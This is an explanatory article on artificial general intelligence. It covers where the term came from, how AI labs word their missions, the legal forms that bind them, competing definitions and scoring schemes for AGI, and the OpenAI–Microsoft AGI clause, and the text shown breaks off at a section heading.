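# Artificial general intelligence as the stated goal of AI labs: what it means, whom it should benefit and who should control it

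## What is AGI, and which companies say they are building it?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is commonly defined as an AI system that would match or exceed human abilities across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, gives this common definition in its briefing *AGI* and warns that definitions vary. People set very different thresholds for AGI, so whether any existing system already qualifies depends on the threshold used.

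The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow AI, which does one kind of task. The chess computer Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins better than any human scientist. As IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* points out, systems like these are arguably superhuman already, but only at the task their makers designed them for.

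AGI used to be a topic for a small circle of researchers and futurists. Several large companies now say they exist to build it, or something very like it. One of them, Anthropic, filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put the valuation as high as $2 trillion. These companies also say that what they build should benefit all of humanity, and some have written that promise into their legal documents.

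### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about war prepared for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud, who was at the University of Maryland, was mostly worried about "assemblers", hypothetical machines that would build things molecule by molecule, including copies of themselves. A country with assemblers could repeatedly double its arsenal in very little time. Its rivals would know this and feel pressure to start their own build-up first, or to strike first.

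Gubrud saw AGI as a second route to the same danger. He thought that people, more than materials or technology, limit how fast a country can produce weapons and fight, and that replacing them would remove this limit. People get tired, make mistakes and resist orders they find senseless. By advanced AGI he meant AI that could "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", learn about the world in general and think with what it had learned, and do almost any job in industry or war that would otherwise take a human mind. Under his definition, these systems need not resemble a brain or be conscious, as long as they can replace people in work such as running a mine, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

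He also thought that a computer that matched human intelligence would probably soon surpass it. It could reason as well as a person but work without breaks, with direct access to databases and fast calculation, and its owners could copy it instead of spending twenty years educating each new one.

This paper already contains much of the later argument about AGI. Gubrud asked how societies would provide for former wage-earners once the economy stopped needing their labour, and he listed "feudal concentrations of wealth" in the hands of technology owners among the grimmer possibilities. His remedy was an integrated international security system, built by agreement between nations. He did not consider that a private company might develop the technology on everyone's behalf.

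The term came into circulation about five years after Gubrud's paper, by a separate path that Ben Goertzel describes in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* Around 2002, Goertzel and fellow AI developer Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on approaches to AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel knew would annoy people, so he e-mailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, a researcher who had once worked for him, proposed "artificial general intelligence", though Goertzel has said elsewhere that it may have been Peter Voss, another researcher in the exchange. Springer published the book as *Artificial General Intelligence* in the mid-2000s. Goertzel heard of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

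The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. Goertzel objected that it implied everyone else's systems were weak, which seemed rude to the people who had built Deep Blue. He also objected that philosophers already used the term for a thesis, named by John Searle, about whether a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "AGI" avoided both problems and echoed the "g factor", the general intelligence that psychologists say IQ tests measure.

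Goertzel, one of the people most responsible for spreading the term "artificial general intelligence", had doubts about all three of its words. He conceded that no real system would ever be totally general, since every system would be better at some kinds of problem than at others, and that nobody had a completely clear idea of what intelligence is. He also thought "artificial" was not quite right, because the aim is not just to build tools.

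Legg later co-founded DeepMind, in 2010. Google DeepMind still says the original company set out to build "general AI systems".

### What the companies say they are for

The companies' current mission statements are very similar. *Public Good or Private Gain?*, a study by the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque (2026) for the AI Now Institute, begins with statements by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic that all end with the word "humanity". The table adds Meta, xAI (founded by Elon Musk) and Safe Superintelligence (co-founded by Ilya Sutskever after he left OpenAI, where he was chief scientist). Words in quotation marks are the companies' own, and the rest is paraphrase.

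| Company | Stated purpose | Where the wording appears | Name for the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity" | Website; the Charter has the same aim | AGI |
| Google DeepMind | "to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Website | AI, and "ultimately" AGI |
| Anthropic | "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity" | Certificate of incorporation, as Lévesque quotes it | Advanced AI |
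| Meta | To bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone | Letter from Mark Zuckerberg, July 2025 | Superintelligence |
| xAI | To understand the universe | Launch statement, 2023 | None in the mission; Musk speaks of AGI |
| Safe Superintelligence | To build a safe superintelligence, as its one product | Founding announcement, June 2024 | Superintelligence |

Of the six, only OpenAI mentions AGI in its mission sentence. In its 2016 application for tax exemption, which Lévesque cites, OpenAI wrote about advancing "digital intelligence" instead. OpenAI then defined AGI in its 2018 Charter, a short public statement of principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". On its company page, it now describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". These definitions differ, because a system could be smarter than most people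 in conversation and still be unable to do most jobs.

The mission statement on Google DeepMind pages such as *Finding humour in AI* mentions AI but not AGI. Elsewhere on its site, the company names AGI as the eventual prospect and predicts one of the greatest transformations in history. METR lists Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek among the companies that have stated an intention to build AGI.

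Meta and Safe Superintelligence prefer the term "superintelligence", which usually means AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. In January 2024 Zuckerberg still described Meta's goal as general intelligence, but by mid-2025 he was calling it superintelligence.

Anthropic uses neither word in its statement of purpose. On its company page, *Making AI systems you can rely on*, it repeats the "advanced AI" wording from its incorporation papers. In the October announcement of its share sale, Anthropic (2026) shortens the mission to securing AI's benefits and mitigating its risks. The prospectus for that sale uses other terms for the technology. Barbara Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, quotes a passage on "transformative AI", and the Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* reports that the prospectus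 also uses "Powerful AI" for systems that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Anthropic expects such systems to operate laboratory equipment and robots, and to run for weeks with little or no human intervention.

Anthropic avoids the term "AGI", but its goal is not modest. A system that beats top experts in nearly every cognitive field exceeds most definitions of AGI and is not far short of superintelligence. The choice of word matters in practice because when a company's mission is about AGI, people can ask whether AGI exists yet and whether the company's obligations change once it does. Anthropic's term, "advanced AI", sets no such threshold and already covers the company's current products.

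The companies' mission statements also use different verbs. Google DeepMind's mission is to build AI, and Anthropic's is to develop and maintain it. OpenAI's is to *ensure* an outcome, whoever builds the technology, and OpenAI states in its Charter that it would consider the mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve that outcome. This mission is much larger than making a product responsibly, and it is harder to check because almost anything the company does could count as a contribution.

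### The legal vocabulary

Publishing a mission on a website does not by itself make it legally binding. When Google went public in 2004, it put its motto, "Don't Be Evil", prominently in its prospectus, but Ortutay notes that the words had no legal force. Whether a mission binds anyone depends on the kind of organisation that holds it.

A nonprofit is an organisation without owners. It can charge for its work and run a surplus, but it must spend the surplus on its stated purpose and may not pay it out as dividends. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit, and OpenAI says it governs the OpenAI Group, a for-profit company.

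The board of directors has final legal authority over a corporation, including a nonprofit one, and this includes the power to hire and dismiss the chief executive. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect the board. At Anthropic, shareholders share that power with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company.

A fiduciary is someone who holds power over another's interests and has a legal duty to use it loyally and carefully on their behalf. A trustee who looks after a child's inheritance is a standard example. Company directors are also fiduciaries, and in an ordinary for-profit they owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders. These duties can limit the directors' choices. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave Ortutay the example of Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the Twitter directors'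 advisers' estimate of the company's worth that, according to Gadinis, the directors would have breached their duties by turning it down, even if they had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) is meant to ease that problem. It is a for-profit company that can pay dividends to its shareholders, but its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with a state. Anthropic's directors must weigh shareholder interests against the responsible development of advanced AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The OpenAI Group is also a PBC. Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Alphabet, which Lévesque classes as a traditional for-profit corporation.

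The law does not tell directors how much weight to give each interest when they balance them, so the form lets a board turn down money for the sake of its mission but does much less to require it. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic also has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it is benefiting society. Its 318-page prospectus uses the capitalised phrase "Company Purpose" 42 times, according to the Los Angeles Times, and warns that Anthropic cannot assure investors it will achieve that purpose. Such warnings are routine in prospectuses, and it would be unfair to read this one as a confession, but it is a reasonable guide to how far investors, or anyone else, can hold the company to its purpose.

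A charitable trust is a stricter arrangement, in which someone holds assets for a public purpose and may not divert them to private gain. If a donor leaves land in trust for a hospital, the trustees cannot later build a hotel there instead and keep the profits. The beneficiary is the public, but members of the public mostly have no right to sue. In the United States, enforcement falls to each state's attorney general, its chief legal officer, who supervises charities and can take them to court. For OpenAI, the most important are the attorneys general of California, where the company has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated.

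### Three separate disputes

Arguments about AGI companies tend to run several disagreements together, and it helps to pull them apart.

People disagree about what counts as AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the spread of the term has created an "illusion of consensus", in which people assume they share a goal because they use the same word. The paper attributes much of the disagreement to values, since people who want different things from the technology define AGI differently. If that is right, better measurement alone will not resolve the disagreement.

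Another disagreement is over what benefiting everyone requires. People who agree on what AGI is and when it arrived could still disagree about whether humanity has benefited if most people get a cheap subscription while a few thousand shareholders get the profits. "All of humanity" and "the long-term benefit of humanity" may not mean the same thing either, since the first phrase raises the question of how to share the gains among people and the second that of how to weigh the present against the future.

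The last dispute is over who decides. Lévesque finds that the leading companies all start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives, yet all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. This strong claim needs testing against each company's record. But even if it is wrong, the dispute over control matters, because whoever controls a lab also gets the first say on the other two questions: whether its systems have reached AGI, and whether what it does with them counts as a benefit.

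## How do developers and researchers define AGI?

A definition of AGI has to specify which tasks count, how well a system must do them, and whose performance sets the standard. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of paid work, while Google DeepMind and a large group of academics define it in terms of human mental abilities. An older theoretical approach is based on how well a system handles problems it has never met, and in its purest form doesn't refer to humans. The same system can qualify as AGI under one definition and not another, even when everyone accepts the same test results.

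### Paid work

In the mission sentence of its Charter, OpenAI describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It doesn't explain any of these words, and each phrase can be read in more than one way.

OpenAI's phrase "highly autonomous" rules out a system that needs a person to steer it at every step, however good its answers are. OpenAI does not state how long the system must work alone, but METR's working definition requires a system to do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert would, including complicated projects lasting months.

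"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans, or at what cost. A system might do better than the average accountant but worse than the best one. If a system drafts better contracts than a lawyer but costs ten times as much to run, it outperforms the lawyer even though few people would buy it.

The phrase "most economically valuable work" is the hardest to apply, because the result depends on whether work is measured by jobs, wages or hours. In a hypothetical economy of 100 workers, 45 people do desk jobs for $90,000 a year and 55 do physical jobs for $50,000. A system that outperforms people at all desk work but can do nothing physical would fall short of "most" by jobs, since only 45% are desk jobs. It would qualify by wages, because desk workers earn about 60% of the total. If everyone works the same hours and the physical workers spend a fifth of theirs on paperwork, the system would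 also qualify by hours, because it could do 56% of all hours worked.

Automation can also change the share. Once machines do a task cheaply, its price tends to fall, and more of the economy's value shifts to work that machines still cannot do. A system could meet the definition at this year's prices and fail it at prices a few years later, even if it performed just as well.

Read literally, OpenAI's definition includes physical work, since people pay for building, nursing and cooking. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), who introduced Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" in *Position*, doubt that OpenAI meant this, because it closed its robotics research division in 2021. The closure is fairly thin evidence, as a company can close a team for many reasons without changing its idea of the goal.

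Morris and colleagues credit the Charter definition with focusing on what a system can do, not how it works inside, and with offering a possible measure, economic value. They object that some abilities, such as artistic creativity or emotional intelligence, have no clear price. Prices may reflect these abilities indirectly, since creative people sell books and emotionally intelligent people may run companies well, but it is unclear whether they capture everything people mean by intelligence.

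Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also describes his goal in terms of expert work but sets a higher standard. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he avoids the term AGI because of its science-fiction associations and uses "powerful AI" instead. He means a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can, and it asks for clarification when necessary. Like the systems in Anthropic's prospectus, it can work alone for weeks and operate robots and laboratory equipment, though it has no body of its own.

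Amodei's definition also includes scale and speed, while the others cover only the ability of one system. The developer could run millions of copies at once, each working perhaps ten to a hundred times faster than a person, which is why he compares the result to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei gives no test for meeting his definition, and the human standard is a bit odd, because Nobel laureates are rarely outstanding outside their own field. He also doesn't specify whether the system must keep learning after training.

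### Levels instead of a finish line

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions before proposing their own. They thought the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, mostly shows how easy people are to fool. They set aside consciousness because scientists have no agreed way to test for it. They also disagreed with Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who argued in 2023 that the best language models were already AGI because they could discuss many topics and attempt many tasks. Morris and colleagues thought a model that can write code, but not reliably get it right, is general but does not perform well enough to count as AGI.

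Their framework therefore rates a system on two scales. Performance is how well it does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill, so its English writing is compared with that of adults who are literate and fluent in English. Generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The grid below gives their examples from September 2023.

| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General system |
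|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Humans doing online piecework |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | "Emerging AGI": ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
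| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold | Not yet achieved (superintelligence) |

A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In 2023 ChatGPT wrote short essays and simple code at the Competent level, but its overall level was Emerging because its mathematics and factual accuracy were much weaker. Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" best matched most earlier ideas of AGI. They placed the Charter definition two levels higher, at "Exceptional AGI", based on a demanding reading of "outperform humans". If beating the typical skilled worker is enough, the Charter definition belongs much closer to Competent.

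The framework covers only non-physical tasks. The authors think robotic skill makes a system more general, but they do not require it. They do consider the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, because no developer can prepare a system in advance for everything people might ask of it. They also want systems to recognize when to ask a person for help.

The grid does not include a test. Morris and colleagues did not propose a list of tasks, and they left open whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They also declined to set a pass mark. The grid refers to "most" tasks, but elsewhere they expect the pass mark to be a very high percentage, though probably below 100%, since people are inconsistent too. Two people could use the same grid and reach different answers if one counts 60% as "most" and the other requires 95%. It is much easier to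 show that a system has *not* reached a level, because a critic only has to find things that people can typically do and the system can't.

If ChatGPT was already "Emerging AGI" in 2023, a scale also lets people ask which level AGI has reached instead of whether it exists. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has moved in a similar direction. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes him in 2024 as no longer thinking of AGI as "a moment in time". This view may well be more accurate, but people still need a date to apply a promise that depends on AGI having arrived.

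This framework has a separate scale for autonomy, from level 0, where a person does everything, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to level 5, where the AI acts as an independent agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels possible, but people choose how much independence to give the system. If a hospital used an Expert AGI only for second opinions, Morris and colleagues would still consider it an AGI, whereas the Charter definition requires a system to be highly autonomous.

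Google DeepMind has since tried to supply the missing measurements. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides human thinking into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the basic eight.

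Evaluators would test a system on several tasks for each faculty and give a large sample of people the same tasks under the same conditions. The tasks should be private so that developers cannot train on the answers, and an independent party should audit the tasks and results. The evaluators would then calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty, producing a profile of ten scores. A system below the human median on even one faculty would probably struggle with some real-world tasks. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half the sample on each faculty, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

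Burnell and colleagues do not state which of these profiles counts as AGI. They compare systems with a sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, chosen to represent the population, whereas the percentiles in the 2023 grid refer to people skilled at the task. The 50th percentile in one Google DeepMind paper is therefore not equivalent to the 50th percentile in the other, since outperforming the median adult at reasoning is different from outperforming the median engineer at engineering.

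As of March 2026, the framework was still more of a plan than a measurement. Its profiles describe hypothetical systems, and its authors found large gaps in the available tests for learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. Those abilities are among the most likely to determine whether a system counts as AGI.

### A score out of 100

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) went further in *A Definition of AGI* by producing a numerical score. They define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". To measure this, they used the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of statistical work on which mental test scores rise and fall together. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow the theory to some degree.

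One version of the theory lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, and built their ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI. The table gives their scores for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

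| Domain (10 points each) | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated card-sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
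| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Spot which flat shape will not fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Judge whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles with a mouse for 20 seconds | 3 | 3 |
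| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored full marks in mathematics and zero for storing new memories, the kind of uneven profile that Hendrycks and colleagues call "jagged". They argue that developers hide the weak spots with workarounds. A model that cannot form lasting memories can reread a huge amount of text at the start of each session, and a model that misremembers facts can search the web. They expect rereading to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. In October 2025 they thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. The table covers only two models from that time, and later models would need to be tested separately.

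The equal weights have drawn the most criticism. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) imagines a system that scores 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage. It gains 9 points for speed and loses only 10 for memory. Reynolds doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it cannot retain anything from one session to the next.

GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on how the domains are weighted. Without the long-term storage domain, its published scores add up to 57 points out of 90, or 63%. If that domain counted for 30% of the total and the other nine shared the remaining 70%, the same test results would give GPT-5 about 44%.

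*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) points out that the total score is an arithmetic mean, which lets strength in one domain make up for weakness in another. It proposes a measure of how balanced the abilities are. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes the result zero, and GPT-5 would score zero. That seems too harsh for a model that can do so much, but 57% seems too generous if the other abilities depend on memory.

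Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They describe equal weighting as one of many possible schemes, chosen to reward breadth, and warn that the total could mislead. For example, a system with a score of 90 but no long-term storage would have a form of amnesia. They sensibly recommend publishing the whole profile with the total, though headlines tend to include only the total.

The definition does have an advantage over task lists that AI researchers compile themselves. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares several families of AGI definition, notes that psychologists fixed the broad structure in advance. Nobody can therefore quietly narrow the ten domains after seeing where a favoured system does well, but researchers still decide how to adapt the human tests, how to weight them and who certifies the result. The paper also notes that a system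 could cover all ten domains and still fail to cope with new conditions, which the definition does not test separately.

The human standard is also high, since a score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every tested ability. Hendrycks and colleagues say this is more than having a college degree. Many well-educated adults would presumably lose points on calculus, musical judgment or art history. A score of 100 is therefore a cautious threshold for calling a machine AGI, and a system could match the typical graduate without reaching it.

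### Performance in any possible environment

All the definitions so far use humans as the yardstick. Shane Legg, who had suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a measure that would apply equally to people, dogs, robots and chatbots. They began with informal definitions from psychologists and AI researchers and boiled them down to one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, then turned this into a formula:

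$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

The terms mean the following:

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the universal intelligence of the agent $\pi$. An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game of chess. It determines what the agent observes next and how much reward it gets, so the goal is part of the environment.
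- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a very short program can print it. A random string of that length almost certainly has no short program.
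- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of about one in a thousand and a 20-bit environment about one in a million.

An agent's universal intelligence score is its expected reward in each environment, multiplied by that environment's weight and added up across the set. Deep Blue gets a high reward in the chess environment, but chess has a small weight and Deep Blue fails almost everywhere else, so its score is very low. A crude program scores higher if it keeps statistics on which actions led to reward, because it can exploit simple patterns in many environments.

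The weights are necessary because the set of environments is infinite, and counting them all equally would not give a finite total. Legg and Hutter justified their choice of weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. On an intelligence test, for example, the correct number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

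No computer can calculate the score. To find the shortest program for an environment, one would have to run all the shorter candidates and see what each produces. Some of them run forever, and no general method can identify which ones. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable", meaning that longer calculations can approach the true value but never determine it exactly. Legg and Hutter had already suggested a practical substitute that generates random environments, tests the agent in each, and weights the results by the length of the programs. They also identified the agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construct called AIXI. It considers every possible environment and future before it acts, and it is not computable either.

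The choice of weights is also open to challenge. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the definition. Short programs dominate the total, so most of the score comes from performance in very simple environments, and a task as complicated as running a business adds almost nothing. The weights also depend on which abstract computer runs the programs. Switching computers changes each program's length by no more than a fixed amount, but a difference of 10 bits can change a weight about a thousandfold. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching could reverse the ranking of two agents.

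The formula has no threshold for AGI and no human standard, so it cannot be used to decide whether a given product is AGI. Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score, and thought humans might not do especially well against some learning algorithms, because much of the brain specialises in handling input from human senses. The idea remains influential. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report on the path to superintelligence, defines progress in AI as a rise in a hypothetical Legg-Hutter score, which gives "more intelligent" a precise meaning.

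### Learning new skills efficiently

The Legg-Hutter formula also has no term for how an agent acquired its abilities. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, thought this mattered more than anything else. When a person plays chess well, we infer that they are intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and they must have used some general ability to learn it. We cannot infer the same from a chess program's skill. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argues that developers can achieve almost any level of skill on a task by building in enough knowledge or supplying enough training data, so high skill on one task does not show that a system could cope with another.

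François Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Measuring it means accounting for priors (what the system knew at the start), experience (how much practice it had) and generalisation difficulty (roughly, how far the new situations differ from the practice ones). If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice on unfamiliar tasks, the more intelligent one will end up more skilled.

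In his formal version, Chollet attributes intelligence to the system that learns a task rather than to what it learns. An "intelligent system" practises a task and produces a "skill program", a frozen copy of what it has learned. Evaluators then test the program on new situations, without further help from the system. For example, a procedure for training game-playing networks would be an intelligent system, and a finished network that plays one game would be a skill program.

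A fair comparison between AI systems and people requires both to start with similar knowledge. Chollet drew on research in child development to list four kinds of knowledge that humans seem to be born with: objects are solid and lasting; some objects are agents with goals; small numbers and simple arithmetic; and basic geometry, such as distance and the difference between inside and outside. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), is meant to require no other knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet kept language out of the puzzles, along with learned symbols such as arrows.

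He tied this definition to human-like intelligence and did not present it as the only correct one. His formalism also lets the evaluator decide which tasks are valuable. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue that discusses his paper, accepts that learning efficiently is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole everyday idea reduces to it. An employer might also object that a system that already knows medicine, law and engineering is extremely useful, however much data it was trained on. ARC tests an important ability, but that ability is only a small part of what the ten-part frameworks cover, so a high score is better evidence of one component of AGI than of AGI itself. The same gap between a test and what it is meant to measure comes up in the argument over OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

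### One system, several verdicts

Suppose a company releases a system called Clerk. It does most remote office tasks, such as drafting contracts, keeping accounts, writing software and answering customers, better than the professionals who do them now. It has no body. It can work alone for a day or so, but it cannot learn across months, so in March it repeats a mistake its manager corrected in January.

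| Definition | Is Clerk AGI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | Depends on the reading | Yes if only desk work counts and a day alone is "highly autonomous"; otherwise it depends on whether "most" refers to jobs, hours or wages |
| METR's working definition | No | It requires projects that last months |
| Amodei's "powerful AI" | No | Better than most professionals is below Nobel level, and a day alone is less than weeks |
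| Levels of AGI | At least "Emerging AGI" | "Competent" or higher only if learning within a single session counts as learning new skills |
| Burnell and colleagues' profile | No set threshold | Probably below the human median on learning and memory |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' AGI score | No | At most 90 out of 100, because long-term memory storage scores zero |
| Universal intelligence | No verdict | No threshold, and nobody can compute the score |
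| Skill-acquisition efficiency | Unclear | Office skill is not evidence either way; evaluators would have to test how fast Clerk learns unfamiliar tasks |

Clerk's lack of a body matters only under the Charter, and only on some readings of it. Its poor memory counts against it under many more definitions. Nearly everyone who has tried to define AGI carefully has left out physical skill, even though people often picture AGI as a robot.

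Now suppose the company gives Clerk a notebook, and Clerk writes down each correction and reads its notes every morning. Hendrycks and colleagues would probably call this a workaround for a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues want evaluators to test the whole system, including any built-in tools, so if the notebook works, Clerk's memory score should go up. They acknowledge a drawback: a system's apparent intelligence then depends partly on its equipment, as if a person became cleverer by picking up a calculator. Whether the notebook brings Clerk closer to AGI depends on whether AGI requires a system to have its own internal memory or only to be able to remember by some means.

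### Ability and deployment

Some definitions go further than the Charter and rely on economic results. METR gives two examples, $100 billion in profits and growth of 10% a year in the world economy. A system can meet these tests only after people use it on a large scale, whereas it can meet the cognitive definitions through a demonstration alone. Morris and colleagues insist that a demonstration should be enough, because laws, ethical worries and public resistance can keep a capable system out of use.

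The Charter definition falls awkwardly between the two. Morris and colleagues criticise it for implying that a system must be deployed before anyone can see its economic value. This is slightly unfair, since "outperform" refers to ability, and a company could in principle compare its system with paid professionals in private. In practice, though, seeing a system do most of the economy's work would be the most convincing evidence that it can.

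The gap between ability and use could last for years. If Clerk passed every office test tomorrow, law firms would still have to decide who is liable for its errors, regulators might require a human signature, and companies would need time to reorganise around it. Economic statistics might barely change at first. Even people willing to use a system may not get its full benefit. In 2023, Morris and colleagues rated DALL-E 2 as expert-level at making images, but thought it might be only competent in practice because most people did not know how to write instructions that produced its best results.

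A company could also pass a profit test for AGI by selling enough narrow AI products, even if its systems could not remember a conversation from the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions in economic value without being intelligent.

If a lab's obligations depend on an economic definition of AGI, it could have a system with general human-level ability for years before those obligations change. If they depend on a cognitive definition, they could change before the system is released, when the lab itself has most of the evidence about what the system can do.

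## Who decides when AGI has been reached?

Between 2019 and April 2026, OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft, a major investor, under which reaching AGI would reduce or end some of Microsoft's rights. The two companies therefore needed a way to decide when AGI had arrived. They revised it several times, then agreed on terms that no longer depended on AGI. About four months later, OpenAI's president told reporters that he thought AGI was here.

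### The AGI clause

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, which needed the money for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cover its costs by licensing some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as the preferred partner for selling them. Greg Brockman, the co-founder who wrote the announcement, thought building a product instead would have changed OpenAI's focus. He told Fortune (2019) that OpenAI had "the option but not the obligation" to license any given technology.

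Under its licence from OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI, according to Willison (2026) in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. This let OpenAI sell its early work to pay for AGI without selling AGI itself. Willison quotes the financial columnist Matt Levine, who in 2023 imagined how the arrangement might end, with OpenAI's nonprofit board writing investors a cheque for their capped return and going back to running OpenAI for humanity. The investors would have no legal recourse because they had agreed to it.

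Someone still had to decide whether a system was AGI or pre-AGI, and OpenAI had already published two descriptions of AGI that could lead to different decisions. The Charter's description was about paid work. In the 2019 announcement, Brockman described a system that could master a field "to the world-expert level", and more fields than any one human could, like a tool with the combined skills of Curie, Turing and Bach. A system that made discoveries in physics and medicine but couldn't run a payroll department might be AGI under Brockman's description but not the Charter's.

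OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had been reached, according to Fortune (2025), and TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* says its board held that power. Declaring AGI early would have freed OpenAI from Microsoft's rights, so Microsoft benefited from each year of delay. OpenAI also had a reason to wait, since it depended on Microsoft's money and computers. Outsiders could do little to check a declaration because the 2019 announcement did not include a test for AGI.

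#### The $100 billion test

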